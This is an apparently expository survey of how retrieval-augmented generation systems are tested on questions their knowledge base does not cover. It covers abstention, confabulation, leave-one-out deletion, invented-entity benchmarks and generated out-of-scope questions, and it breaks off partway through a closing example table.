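# Out-of-distribution evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation with partial knowledge-base coverage

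## Retrieval-augmented generation, partial coverage and the meanings of "out of distribution"

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a chosen set of documents, called the knowledge base. Software searches the knowledge base for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. Organisations like RAG because they decide what the documents contain, whereas nobody decides in detail what a model retains from its training.

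No knowledge base covers everything people ask of it. A good system therefore has to answer when the documents support an answer and otherwise abstain, for example by telling the user that the documents do not contain the answer. Tests with partial coverage mix covered and uncovered questions, so a system cannot do well by always answering or always abstaining. Researchers often call such tests "out-of-distribution" evaluation, but they mean different things by the term.

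### From documents to an answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) describes the original RAG system, which used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as its knowledge base. The researchers split the articles into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An encoder turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the researchers stored the embeddings in an index built for fast search. When a question arrives, a RAG system embeds it too, and a component called the retriever fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Present-day systems usually put those chunks in the prompt beside the question, and the model generates a reply. The passages that reach the prompt for one question are called that question's supplied context.

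Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, write the process as a product:

$$P(a \mid q, D) = P_\phi(D^r \mid q)\, P_\theta(a \mid q, D^r)$$

Here *q* is the question, *D* the knowledge base, *D^r* the few passages the retriever φ picks out, and *a* the answer the model θ generates. To answer *q*, the model uses only *D^r* from the knowledge base.

The British government runs a large system of this kind, GOV.UK Chat, which *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2026) describes as a conversational RAG system. GDS released it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance (GDS, 2026). According to the official user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat*, the tool answers questions using only GOV.UK guidance but can still hallucinate.

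A smaller, imaginary case shows how that can happen. A town council has a benefits assistant whose documents explain who can get a heating grant and how to apply. A resident asks about a claimant who moves in with a relative, which the documents don't cover. A plain retriever returns the closest chunks however poorly they match the question, so the model receives a passage on eligibility for the grant and another on changes of address for a different benefit. These are near-miss passages, which are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. The model can then abstain or invent a rule that sounds like the council's. Such an invented rule is a confabulation, though most of the literature calls it a "hallucination".

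A knowledge base can also cover only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, built a small test from three-part questions. In one, a person moving to Britain asks whether they must pay the immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. One version of the supplied material covers the payment and the family but omits whether healthcare is free after paying. That version doesn't support the tempting conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family.

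### Three causes of missing evidence

If the resident gets a wrong answer or none, the council's documents may lack the rule, which makes this an uncovered question. The documents may instead contain the rule, but the retriever ranked other chunks above it, which is a retrieval miss. Or the gold passage, the one containing the rule, may have reached the prompt and the model failed to use it. The resident cannot tell these failures apart, but the council needs to because the remedies differ. An uncovered question requires a new page, a retrieval miss requires repairs to the search, and a failure to use the gold passage requires a change to the model or its instructions.

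The cause also determines which component is at fault for an abstention. After a retrieval miss, a model that abstains has responded correctly to what it received. A test of the model alone will therefore mark the abstention as correct, but a test of the whole system will mark it as an error (over-abstention) because the system's documents cover the question.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, sorted the failures of commercial RAG products along these lines by checking whether the retrieved text contained the answer. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products, but they report that in pilot runs a third of that product's failures were abstentions when the retrieved text contained the answer.

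*Signed but Steerable* (2026) deliberately produced the same failure by cutting the supplied context to its three best sentences. The words of the answer remained in 96% of the shortened contexts, but correct answers fell from 75% to 44%, and abstentions on answerable questions rose from 13% to 43%. Restoring the neighbouring sentences reduced abstentions to 30% but doubled wrong answers to 25%. A careless model may not explain all of these results, because a context can contain the answer's words and still be insufficient, meaning that a reader could not draw a plausible, definite answer from it.

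Telling an uncovered question from a retrieval miss is harder still for a model during a search, because searching by meaning always returns something related. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) suggests that when a model searches by exact words and combinations of words, repeated failures are a fairly clear sign that the evidence is absent. With that kind of search, the average refusal rate on questions whose gold passages the researchers had deleted rose from 77% to 83%.

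### What the documents contain and what the model remembers

A language model also has parametric knowledge, which it acquires in training. The answer to a question can therefore be in the documents, in the model's parametric knowledge, in both or in neither. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into these four groups and used them to train models. They asked the model each question several times without any passages, and counted the answer as parametric knowledge if the share of correct responses passed a threshold. For the documents, they considered only the passages retrieved for the question, so their groups don't separate questions the knowledge base doesn't cover from questions whose answer the retriever missed.

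| | In the model's memory | Not in the model's memory |
|---|---|---|
| **In the documents** | Answer from the documents | Answer from the documents |
| **Not in the documents** | Disputed: abstain (strict grounding) or answer from memory (general assistant) | Abstain |

Three of the cells are largely uncontroversial. When neither source contains the answer, Sun and colleagues even train the model against the correct answer, arguing that rewarding a right answer without evidence may encourage speculation.

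Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the answer is only in its memory. Sun and colleagues want "I don't know" only when both memory and retrieval fail, so they think the model should answer. *ERA* (2026) reuses the grid and agrees that the model should ideally put its internal knowledge first when retrieval fails or brings in noise. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, take the opposite view for chatbots on Singapore government policy, discouraging even correct answers from memory because nobody knows where a model's memory stops being reliable. Likewise, do Rosario and colleagues count every answer to an uncovered question as a violation, even if it is correct. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, also study strict grounding, but concede in a footnote that in many applications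 the model is expected to use what it remembers.

Each position is reasonable for some products, but the strict one seems right for a benefits office. The figures in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* show why. The knowledge base in that study lacked the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers put each of the 18 to every product three times. The product running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33 of them. That accuracy might be acceptable when little is at stake, but a claimant should not rely on it, and cannot tell which answers came from the documents.

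How much the choice of rule matters depends on the test. Sun and colleagues counted the questions in the disputed cell for two models from 2023. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the cell held 40 of 3,610 questions, or about 1%. For the larger Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it held 1,978 of 11,108, or 18%. The choice of rule could therefore change a ranking on TriviaQA while barely affecting the Natural Questions result.

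Results also depend on whether the model has been told to answer only from the supplied material. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and on none of them after a single sentence with that instruction was added. Such an instruction does not always work. The Gemini product's prompt also required answers grounded in the knowledge base and supplied a phrase for declining, but the product still answered nearly everything.

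### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

In machine learning, out-of-distribution data are data unlike a model's training data. In their survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term broadly to include changes in domain, concept and population, and consider a changing database the most significant case for RAG. Researchers studying abstention use it, or near-synonyms, in three narrower senses.

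One is a question outside the knowledge base. Li and colleagues give this an exact form. They define the relevance of a knowledge base to a question as the largest gain in the chance of a correct answer that any selection of its documents can bring to any model:

$$r(q \mid D) = \sup_{\theta}\Big\{\sup_{D^r \subseteq D} P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid q, D^r) - P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid q)\Big\}$$

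If the gain is zero, the question is "out-of-knowledge". Li and colleagues acknowledge that computing the gain is impossible in practice because it means trying every selection of documents. They estimate it by comparing the similarity between the question and its retrieved passages with the same measure for questions known to be answerable.

"Out of distribution" can also mean that a question comes from a different subject area. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the first sense in its definition, calling a query "out-of-domain" if the knowledge base cannot support a grounded answer. But for most of their tests, which span 16 subject areas, the researchers took the out-of-domain queries from areas other than the knowledge base's own. This is convenient but makes the task much easier. In *Signed but Steerable*, the system refused 99% of questions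 from outside the corpus but only 66% of unanswerable questions on the corpus's own topics. A high score on off-topic questions is therefore poor evidence about cases like the resident and the heating grant. Assuming that questions from another source are unanswerable can also mislabel them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wanted to use hostile messages that 4chan users had sent to a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, but found that its knowledge base could answer some of them and had to label 201 by hand.

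"Out of distribution" can also describe a whole dataset that differs from the one used for training or tuning, which is a distribution shift. Song and colleagues trained models on three question sets and used a fourth, ExpertQA, as their out-of-distribution test. This does not mean the knowledge base lacks the answers to ExpertQA's questions. Distribution shift harms the parts of a system that were fitted to data. *Signed but Steerable* compares scorers meant to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A scorer trained on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD reached 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.70 on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. A scorer trained on MS MARCO reached 0.83 on MS MARCO and 0.63 on SQuAD.

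A question can be uncovered, off-topic or shifted without being either of the others. The resident's question is uncovered, but it is on topic and may closely resemble the questions the council used for tuning. A passport question is off-topic for a benefits assistant, but it is covered if someone once uploaded a page about passports. A covered question about the grant is only shifted if it is typed in text-message shorthand to a system tuned on full sentences. Because papers use "out of distribution" for all three, the source of a test's questions is a safer guide to their type than the label in the title.

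### Unanswerable questions before and after RAG

Tests that reward abstention are older than RAG. The best known is SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. A system reads one paragraph and must either copy the answer from it or abstain. The dataset combines an existing set of answerable questions with 53,775 that crowdworkers wrote to be unanswerable from the paragraph. Each unanswerable question had to be on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which serves as the wrong answer to "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"

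The best system of 2018 scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted ones. The best score was more than 15 points higher when the unanswerable questions were generated automatically. Of 100 sampled questions labeled unanswerable, 7 turned out to have an answer.

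"Unanswerable" in this setting means unanswerable from one paragraph. Asai and Choi, in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), examined 800 unanswerable questions from two later datasets. They separated search problems, where the answer was on the web in an article that retrieval had failed to find, from questions that were vague or rested on a false premise.

In RAG, a search supplies the context, and the model that reads it already has extensive knowledge from training. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed their benchmark, RGB, to account for both. They had ChatGPT write questions from recent news stories, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and used Google to collect web pages for each question. In the "negative rejection" test, the model receives five passages on the subject, none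 of which contains the answer, and should reply that the documents are insufficient. The best of six models did so 45% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, as judged by ChatGPT. When only the prescribed wording counted, no model exceeded 31%. One model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, answered Germany and gave figures from the 2018 Games.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on contexts with deliberately introduced flaws. Even frontier models fell below 50% refusal accuracy on multi-document tasks, and neither size nor extended reasoning helped. In the August 2026 product test by Do Rosario and colleagues, the share of uncovered trials that received an answer ranged from 17% to 98%.

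Strictly speaking, RGB's negative rejection test simulates a retrieval miss, because the answers were on the web and the researchers withheld the passages that contained them. Five passages cannot show whether a whole knowledge base lacks an answer. The test also becomes less effective at preventing models from answering from memory, because a model trained since 2023 may well have read who won the most medals in 2022. SQuAD 2.0 has the same problem with today's models. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which still uses SQuAD 2.0, specifies that the label describes whether the passage supports an answer, regardless of what the model could produce from memory.

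## Making uncovered questions by removing evidence

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid people to write unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0. A researcher can instead take a question that the documents answer, remove the evidence and ask the question again. If nothing else in the documents supports the answer, the system should now abstain, and nobody has to label the question by hand. The council could test its benefits assistant this way in an afternoon by deleting the sentence that gives the savings limit for the heating grant and then asking what the limit is.

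The researcher also still has the deleted answer. If the system replies anyway, comparing the two shows whether it answered from memory or confabulated.

### Know Or Not, step by step

Foo and colleagues at GovTech Singapore and the National University of Singapore built the method into an open-source library called Know Or Not. The software splits a document into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into one or more "atomic facts", statements that make sense on their own. A model then uses each fact alone to write one question with a single correct answer.

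Policy documents often repeat facts, which would invalidate the test, so two filters remove some of the question-answer pairs. The first scores how distinctive each pair's keywords are and drops pairs with low scores. The second keeps a pair only if its embedding has a cosine distance of at least 0.3 from the embedding of every pair already kept, where 0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers raised both thresholds for a set of pension questions that often rephrased one another.

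The surviving pairs then serve as the knowledge base. To test a question, the software leaves out that question's own pair and draws the context from all the others, which is why the researchers call the design "leave-one-out". If *F_i* is the fact behind question *i* and *A_i* is its answer, the design requires that

$$P(A_i \mid F_i) \approx 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(A_i \mid F_j) \approx 0 \ \text{ for every } j \neq i$$

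Only the question's own fact is enough to answer it. Foo and colleagues conclude that the chance of a right answer from the remaining context is also close to zero.

Redundant facts violate the second half of the condition. Suppose the council's savings limit is £16,000, and another page describes a couple with £17,000 who missed out by £1,000. The filters would probably catch a second sentence stating the limit, but they could easily miss the couple's story, which shares few words with a statement of the limit. If a system worked out the limit from the story, the test would count its correct answer as a failure.

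The condition also doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because it applies to the other facts one at a time, whereas the context contains several. If one pair gives the grant as half the winter payment and another gives the winter payment as £600, the two pairs together give the amount of the grant, though neither does alone.

The condition also doesn't prevent a model from answering from memory. One of the library's sample questions is which Apollo mission was the longest, at 12 days, 13 hours and 51 minutes. The pairs left in the context covered topics such as the first Moon landing and the longest Space Shuttle flight. The model correctly answered Apollo 17, but the test counts this as a failure to abstain. Because a model may know the answer anyway, the probabilities have to describe what the text supports.

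### What GPT-4o did on PolicyBench

Foo and colleagues used the library to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions about Singapore government policy: 135 on immigration, 112 on pensions, 55 on road rules for drivers and 29 on health insurance. The immigration and pension questions came from published FAQs, so those questions did not go through the atomic-fact step. The researchers tested only the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the results are now historical.

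They tried three prompts. The basic prompt told the model to cite a numbered fact, or to write "no citation" if none was relevant. The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context and otherwise reply "I don't know". The opinion-based prompt presented the facts as a person's beliefs and asked what that person would say. Earlier researchers had found that this framing kept models closer to their context.

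They also varied the context, giving the model none, all the remaining pairs, the five pairs most similar to the question (basic RAG), or five pairs found with HyDE. In HyDE, a model makes up several answers to the question, and the software searches for pairs that resemble those answers. The table gives the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o abstained. Without context, the researchers ran only the basic prompt, because the other two prompts refer to a context.

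| Prompt | No context | All remaining pairs | Basic RAG | HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.8 | 26.6 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Conservative | – | 49.2 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Opinion-based | – | 32.0 | 38.4 | 39.3 |

When GPT-4o answered, only 23% to 33% of its answers were at least partly correct. The standard was strict, and an answer could fail for leaving out a deadline or an eligibility rule. Even so, the best combination, the conservative prompt with basic RAG, looks poor for a government chatbot. Its percentages work out to 201 abstentions and 130 answers, of which 43 were acceptable and 87 were not, or about one unacceptable answer for every four questions.

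The 1.8% is less serious than it looks, because the basic prompt allows the model to use its memory. The conservative row better shows whether the model follows an instruction to abstain. In that row, GPT-4o abstained less often with all the remaining pairs than with five. Similarly, *Signed but Steerable* found that cutting the supplied context to three sentences raised refusals of unanswerable questions on the corpus's own topics from 66% to 80%. Extra material that doesn't answer the question seems to make models more likely to attempt an answer.

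Foo and colleagues also compare the four policy areas and suggest that a model is most likely to abstain when a question is either simple and general or complex and specialised. Each combination has only one dataset, which is too little data to be convincing.

The health insurance set is especially small. Its 50% accuracy with the basic prompt and basic RAG is the highest such figure apart from road rules without context, but it represents four acceptable answers out of eight.

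Deletion makes grading easier because a judge model (a language model that labels or grades responses) only has to recognise abstentions and compare any answer with the deleted one. GPT-4.1's abstention labels differed from human labels on 4 of 338 responses, and its correctness labels matched human labels on 86% of 206 responses. By contrast, a version of Gemini with web search but without the expected answers accepted 59% of the answers that the main grading had marked unacceptable.

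A larger problem with leave-one-out is that every question is uncovered, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. PolicyBench therefore cannot measure over-abstention, and the table does not show how many good answers the conservative prompt would have prevented. Asking each question again with its own pair left in would fix this with little extra work.

### Invented entities

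Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, built covered and uncovered versions of every question and also tried to prevent models from answering from memory. They began with 2,391 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on more than one Wikipedia article. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace the entities in the documents with invented ones, with the same replacement wherever an entity appeared. Remembering the original answer doesn't help a model, because the right answer is now a name it has never seen.

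Each question then received three sets of five documents. The "answer" set contains the gold document and four distractors, which a keyword search picked from other questions' documents. The "refuse" set contains five distractors. The "conflict" set contains the gold document, a copy with a different invented answer, and three distractors. Gemini checked that no distractor contained the answer, and one researcher checked a tenth of the data by hand.

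Including covered versions of the questions reveals failures that leave-one-out misses. Across four prompts, OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, correctly handled an average of 97% of the "refuse" cases but only 41% of the "answer" cases, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only uncovered questions. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the figures were 94% and 66%. Many of the smaller models had the opposite fault and answered everything.

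To test whether the models could answer from memory, Huq and colleagues also asked the questions without any documents. The 16 models scored between 0.24 and 0.36, where chance is 0.33 for three labels, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the models could not recover the invented answers. They are probably right, but mainly because of how they made the names. The score is weak evidence because the three labels are equally common, so a model that answers every question gets a third of them right regardless of what its answers contain. Searching the replies for the invented name would be a better test, and the researchers note that a score on that measure should be near zero.

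GPT-4o could answer some PolicyBench questions from memory because government policy is on the public web. A model has no such knowledge of an invented person, so abstaining may be easier than it would be in a real system. Invented entities are therefore suited to testing whether a model can recognise missing evidence, but real documents are better for testing whether it will abstain when it has memorised an answer.

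*RECTIFY* (2026) uses an entirely invented knowledge base of 30 short documents about 10 fictional companies, with 84 answerable questions and 16 unanswerable ones. Because the researchers know which documents are relevant to each question, they can tell whether the retriever missed the evidence or the knowledge base lacks it. They acknowledge that the corpus is narrower than a real company's.

### Supplying only distractors

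A researcher can also leave the knowledge base unchanged and withhold the evidence from the prompt. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, do this with questions that a language model writes from two or more related passages. For each relevant passage, they find similar passages in the corpus, and a model labels each of these as relevant or not. They then give the model being tested five of the passages labelled not relevant in place of the retriever's results.

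Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised more than 99% of these questions as unanswerable, and GPT-5-nano about 94%. A correct answer from memory counted as a failure. The scores are far above GPT-4o's on PolicyBench. Newer models may explain part of the difference, and the distractors may explain another part. A model had removed every passage that looked relevant, so the remaining ones may have been so irrelevant that the lack of evidence was obvious. *Signed but Steerable* found a similar contrast between off-topic questions and questions on the corpus's own topics.

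Strictly speaking, TRIAD simulates a retrieval miss, because it removes the evidence from the prompt but leaves it in the corpus. Brehme and Jatowt chose this design partly to avoid searching the whole corpus for other passages that might contain the answer, which they say would take substantial effort. However, the design does not test the retriever. Deleting the gold passages from the knowledge base, as *Rethinking Agentic RAG* does, tests the retriever and generator together. Deleting the evidence for only one step of a multi-step question makes the question partly covered.

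### Deleting from a structured knowledge base

Checking for leftover evidence is much easier when the knowledge base is a graph of facts than when it is text. Each fact is a triple, such as (C. Manning, works at, Stanford). The graph's schema lists the types of entity and the relations that can hold between them. A system answers a question by translating it into a formal query and running that query on the graph.

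Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, used this structure to build GrailQAbility, a set of 50,507 questions. They deleted entity types, relations, entities and facts, in that order, until a third of the questions were unanswerable, with each kind of deletion accounting for about a quarter of those. They marked a question unanswerable only when the deletions had broken every path to every answer, since one reachable answer is enough to keep it answerable. They were more likely to delete obscure items than famous ones, because real databases are less likely to lack famous ones.

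TIARA, the best of the three now-outdated systems tested, produced the right query for 79% of answerable questions when it was trained only on answerable questions. For unanswerable questions, it gave the right query, or correctly reported that none was possible, only 9% of the time. Training on unanswerable questions and adding confidence thresholds raised accuracy on unanswerable questions to 70% but lowered it on answerable ones to 74%.

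The improved system scored even higher when graded on its final answers instead of its queries, reaching 91 out of 100 on unanswerable questions. Much of the difference came from abstentions for the wrong reason. For example, a system might report that the graph lacked a relation when the relation was there and only a fact was missing.

Systems also swapped a deleted relation for a similar one. One question asked which football leagues belong to the same league system as the Highland Football League. After the researchers deleted that relation, a system looked for leagues that play the same sport and returned 152 answers. Similarly, a system that retrieves text can be misled by a passage that nearly answers the question. Patidar and colleagues also report a lenient score that accepts either an abstention or the deleted answer, because a system might legitimately infer the missing fact.

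GrailQAbility also includes a distribution shift. The improved TIARA scored 79% on unanswerable questions when similar gaps had appeared in its training, and 62% when the missing items were new. Among the new gaps, the harder questions combined a missing item with a relation that the system had learned from answerable questions, apparently because the familiar relation made the whole question look answerable.

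The percentage of facts removed from a test indicates little about its difficulty, because which facts are removed matters as much as how many. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed facts from the graph supplied with each question, comparing four rules for choosing those facts under the same removal budget. Performance fell most when the missing facts were next to the answer. Removing facts around the entity named in the question often made no difference and sometimes helped.

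The deleted facts can also remain in another source. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) randomly deletes 20% or 40% of critical triples, but gives the systems a Wikipedia index that covers the entities needed for the reasoning. This is sensible for studying how to repair an incomplete graph, but in a test of abstention, a question would still be covered if the system could find the deleted fact in Wikipedia.

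### Evidence left behind in text

Ordinary text has no list of paths to check. Instead, human annotators usually mark the gold passages, but they generally stop once they have found enough evidence, not all of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in fact-checking, where a model reads a document and decides whether it supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to do either.

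Their test repeats the deletion for four rounds after the model's first verdict. In each round, the software removes the sentences the model cited for its last verdict, and the model tries again. The model should switch to "not enough information", so keeping its original accuracy is bad. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first removal and 22% after the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% after the first and 2% after the fourth.

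Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence to memory, but the change between rounds suggests that memory is only part of the cause. A test with a single deletion would have counted the whole 25% against Gemini, yet nearly all of that disappeared as more sentences were deleted. Some of the later verdicts may have rested on good evidence that the model had not cited the first time, although a shorter document may also make abstaining easier. GPT-4o-mini's remaining 22% looks more like memory.

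Leftover evidence also harms training. Deng and colleagues trained models to abstain on documents with the gold sentences removed. They first had three language models search for evidence the annotators had missed, and counted as evidence whatever a majority found. Without this search, the trained model's score for picking out the right evidence on a set of climate claims fell from 67 to 41.

Searching for the words of the answer takes less work, but it misses evidence that puts the answer differently, like the story of the couple with £17,000. It can also find the words in text that doesn't support the answer. For *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of prompts for small models, one of the researchers read 200 contexts that all contained the listed answer. Eight did not support it, in some cases because the name appeared in the wrong relation to the question.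 Invented names help because they are unlikely to turn up by accident.

Removing evidence can also help check a judge model's accuracy. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) built training examples in which the right response was to abstain, and a judge model flagged 20.4% of them as wrongly labelled. The judge also flagged 23.5% of a control set in which the gold passage had been removed to make abstaining correct. The paper concluded that most of the apparent errors were the judge's own and that the true rate of wrong labels was near 5%. This reasoning holds as long as none of the other passages contained the answer, which removing the gold passage does not guarantee.

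### Gaps that users would not meet

Even a clean deletion may produce an unrealistic question. The Apollo question gives the mission's length to the minute, as someone would write with the source open. A member of the public would be vaguer and might use words that aren't in the documents. Foo and colleagues list more realistic user queries as future work, and suggest having a model write in the voice of different people.

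Deletion also limits what kinds of gap can appear. It removes only facts that somebody once thought important enough to write down, so it can't reproduce a gap like the one found by the resident who asks about moving in with a relative, a situation the council never considered. Patidar and colleagues point out that all their unanswerable questions would become answerable if someone completed the database. This excludes questions with a false premise, such as asking which European university employs someone who works at Stanford, and questions unrelated to the database.

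The gaps also differ in how much related material remains. Leave-one-out removes one fact and keeps its neighbours, so the model still receives plenty of closely related text. This is a fair imitation of a page with one rule missing, but a poor one of a new benefit that the council has not documented at all, where the closest passages would describe other schemes. Deleting every page about one existing benefit would imitate that case better, and the council could run both versions before deciding which failures to fix.

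## Writing and collecting questions the documents do not answer

A researcher can test for gaps that deletion cannot reproduce by keeping the documents unchanged and finding questions they do not answer. A language model can write these questions, or people who haven't read the documents can supply them. Either way, someone has to check that the documents do not contain the answers.

### Leading a model past the document

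A model that has just read a document will naturally write questions that the document answers. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, avoid this by making a model guess at facts it cannot see. They collected 2,000 news articles from January to September 2024, 200 on each of ten topics, and cut each to about 300 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the writing in five steps:

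1. The model lists the article's most important claims as standalone sentences.
2. The software replaces every third claim with "(missing)" and gives the model the list without the article. The model guesses the missing claims, and its guesses replace the originals.
3. The software repeats this for the other two thirds of the list, then runs the whole cycle again, for about three cycles in all. After one cycle every claim is a guess, and later cycles build guesses on guesses.
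4. The model discards any guess that the article or the original claims support.
5. The model writes a question of 13 to 18 words about each remaining guess, then discards questions that it judges the article can answer.

One article reported on American football injuries in September 2024 and mentioned Justin Jefferson of the Minnesota Vikings. The resulting question was how his catching ability affected the team's decision to pick him in the 2020 draft, which the article does not cover. Peng and colleagues chose recent news so that models could not answer from their training data. But a question based on recent news can concern an older event, and the training data may well cover the 2020 draft.

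The finished set has 10,218 out-of-scope questions (53%) and 9,052 that the articles answer. Graduate students checked 216 questions and found 11 wrong labels, about 5%. The out-of-scope questions are also closely related to their source articles. When Peng and colleagues searched all 2,000 articles with five different retrievers, the source article ranked first for 46% to 56% of these questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%.

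The last filter has two weaknesses. It compares a question only with its own article, so another of the 200 sports articles might contain the answer. It is also prompted to check only whether the question mentions people, places, organisations or other entities that the article doesn't, rather than whether the article answers the question. This favours out-of-scope questions with names that aren't in the article, while the prompt for in-scope questions excludes such names. A system could therefore sort many of the questions by looking for these names, without working out what the article supports.

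Peng and colleagues tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 identified only 14% of out-of-scope questions as unanswerable from the article, compared with 62% to 71% for five open models from Meta and Mistral. Adding two worked examples raised GPT-3.5 to 62% and the others to between 77% and 83%. With a prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.3 70B reached 92%. The researchers credit the reasoning ability of larger models, but much of the gain may come from an instruction in that prompt, absent from the plain one, to state when a question could not be answered.

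Peng and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect out-of-scope questions from a model's internal state after it had processed the question and the article. For all three models they tried, the classifier was more accurate than asking the same model directly. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B was roughly as accurate as the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, a model more than 20 times larger. They conclude that the models contain information about scope that their prompted answers don't reflect. That may be right, but the classifiers were trained on ELOQ's questions, so they could also have learned how its out-of-scope questions are worded.

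### Company files, invented articles and search results

For the "Info Not Found" questions in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), a model with file-search tools reads a group of related documents, notes how they differ, and writes a natural question whose details fall just outside what they cover. Only 20 of the benchmark's 500 questions are of this kind. The knowledge base contains 511,962 invented messages, emails, tickets and other files from an imaginary technology company.

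GPT-5.4 abstained correctly on all 20 questions with each of three retrieval methods. This is encouraging, but 20 questions are too few to establish that a system is safe. A system that failed on one such question in seven would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

For *RepliQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), human writers in India produced 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words on imaginary people, places and events. Software summarised each article, and other workers wrote five questions from the summary alone, without knowing which details the full article contained. A third group read the article and either answered each question or marked it unanswerable.

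In each of the dataset's five batches, between 20.57% and 21.04% of the questions are labeled unanswerable. Some of those labels may be wrong, because workers earned the same for marking a question unanswerable as for the slower work of writing an answer and finding the paragraph that supported it, though quality checkers reviewed the results. Monteiro and colleagues spread the release of the batches from June 2024 to June 2025 to delay their use in training, so a model trained since then may have seen all five. In their 2024 tests, models abstained on the unanswerable questions more often when given the article than without it.

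A third set of uncovered questions was a by-product of work on search. For MIRACL, a multilingual dataset, native speakers read a snippet of Wikipedia and wrote a question it prompted. *Making a MIRACL* (2022) notes that they had not yet seen any search results, so Wikipedia might not contain the answer. They then judged whether each of the ten passages returned by a search was relevant. In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) collected the questions for which none of the ten was relevant and added answered ones to make NoMIRACL. For example, a search for what the AC button on a calculator stands for finds the article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button.

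These questions make up 24,825 of NoMIRACL's 56,057, or 44%. The researchers kept all the unanswered questions but left out some of the answered ones, so that figure doesn't measure how often Wikipedia lacks an answer. Wikipedia may also contain some of the missing answers. The researchers list spelling mistakes as one reason a search found nothing relevant, and a search for a misspelt question may have missed a passage that answers it.

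Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues asked models from 2023 and 2024 only whether the passages contained the answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered yes for 36% of the questions without a relevant passage, and the best Llama 2 model did so for more than 80%. Mixtral had the lowest rate, 17%, but it missed the answer in more than 40% of the cases with a relevant passage.

| Test | Documents | Questions | Uncovered share |
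|---|---|---|---|
| ELOQ | 2,000 news articles | 19,270 | 53% |
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench | 511,962 invented company files | 500 | 4% |
| RepliQA | 17,954 invented articles | 89,770 | 21% |
| NoMIRACL | Wikipedia in 18 languages | 56,057 | 44% |

### From far questions to near misses

Models made the fewest false claims on NoMIRACL in Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers suggest this is because these languages have smaller Wikipedias, so a search finds passages that are more obviously irrelevant. If so, a question the documents don't answer is harder when they come closer to answering it.

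Imagine a university's knowledge base on student visas. One page states that students on degree courses may work up to 20 hours a week in term time. The page therefore covers the question "How many hours a week can I work in term time on a degree course?" Here are three questions that the knowledge base doesn't cover:

| Distance | Question | Closest passage | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | How do I renew my driving licence? | Identity documents for a visa application | None |
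| Same subject | How long does a visa decision take in August? | How to apply for a visa | A guess at the number of weeks |
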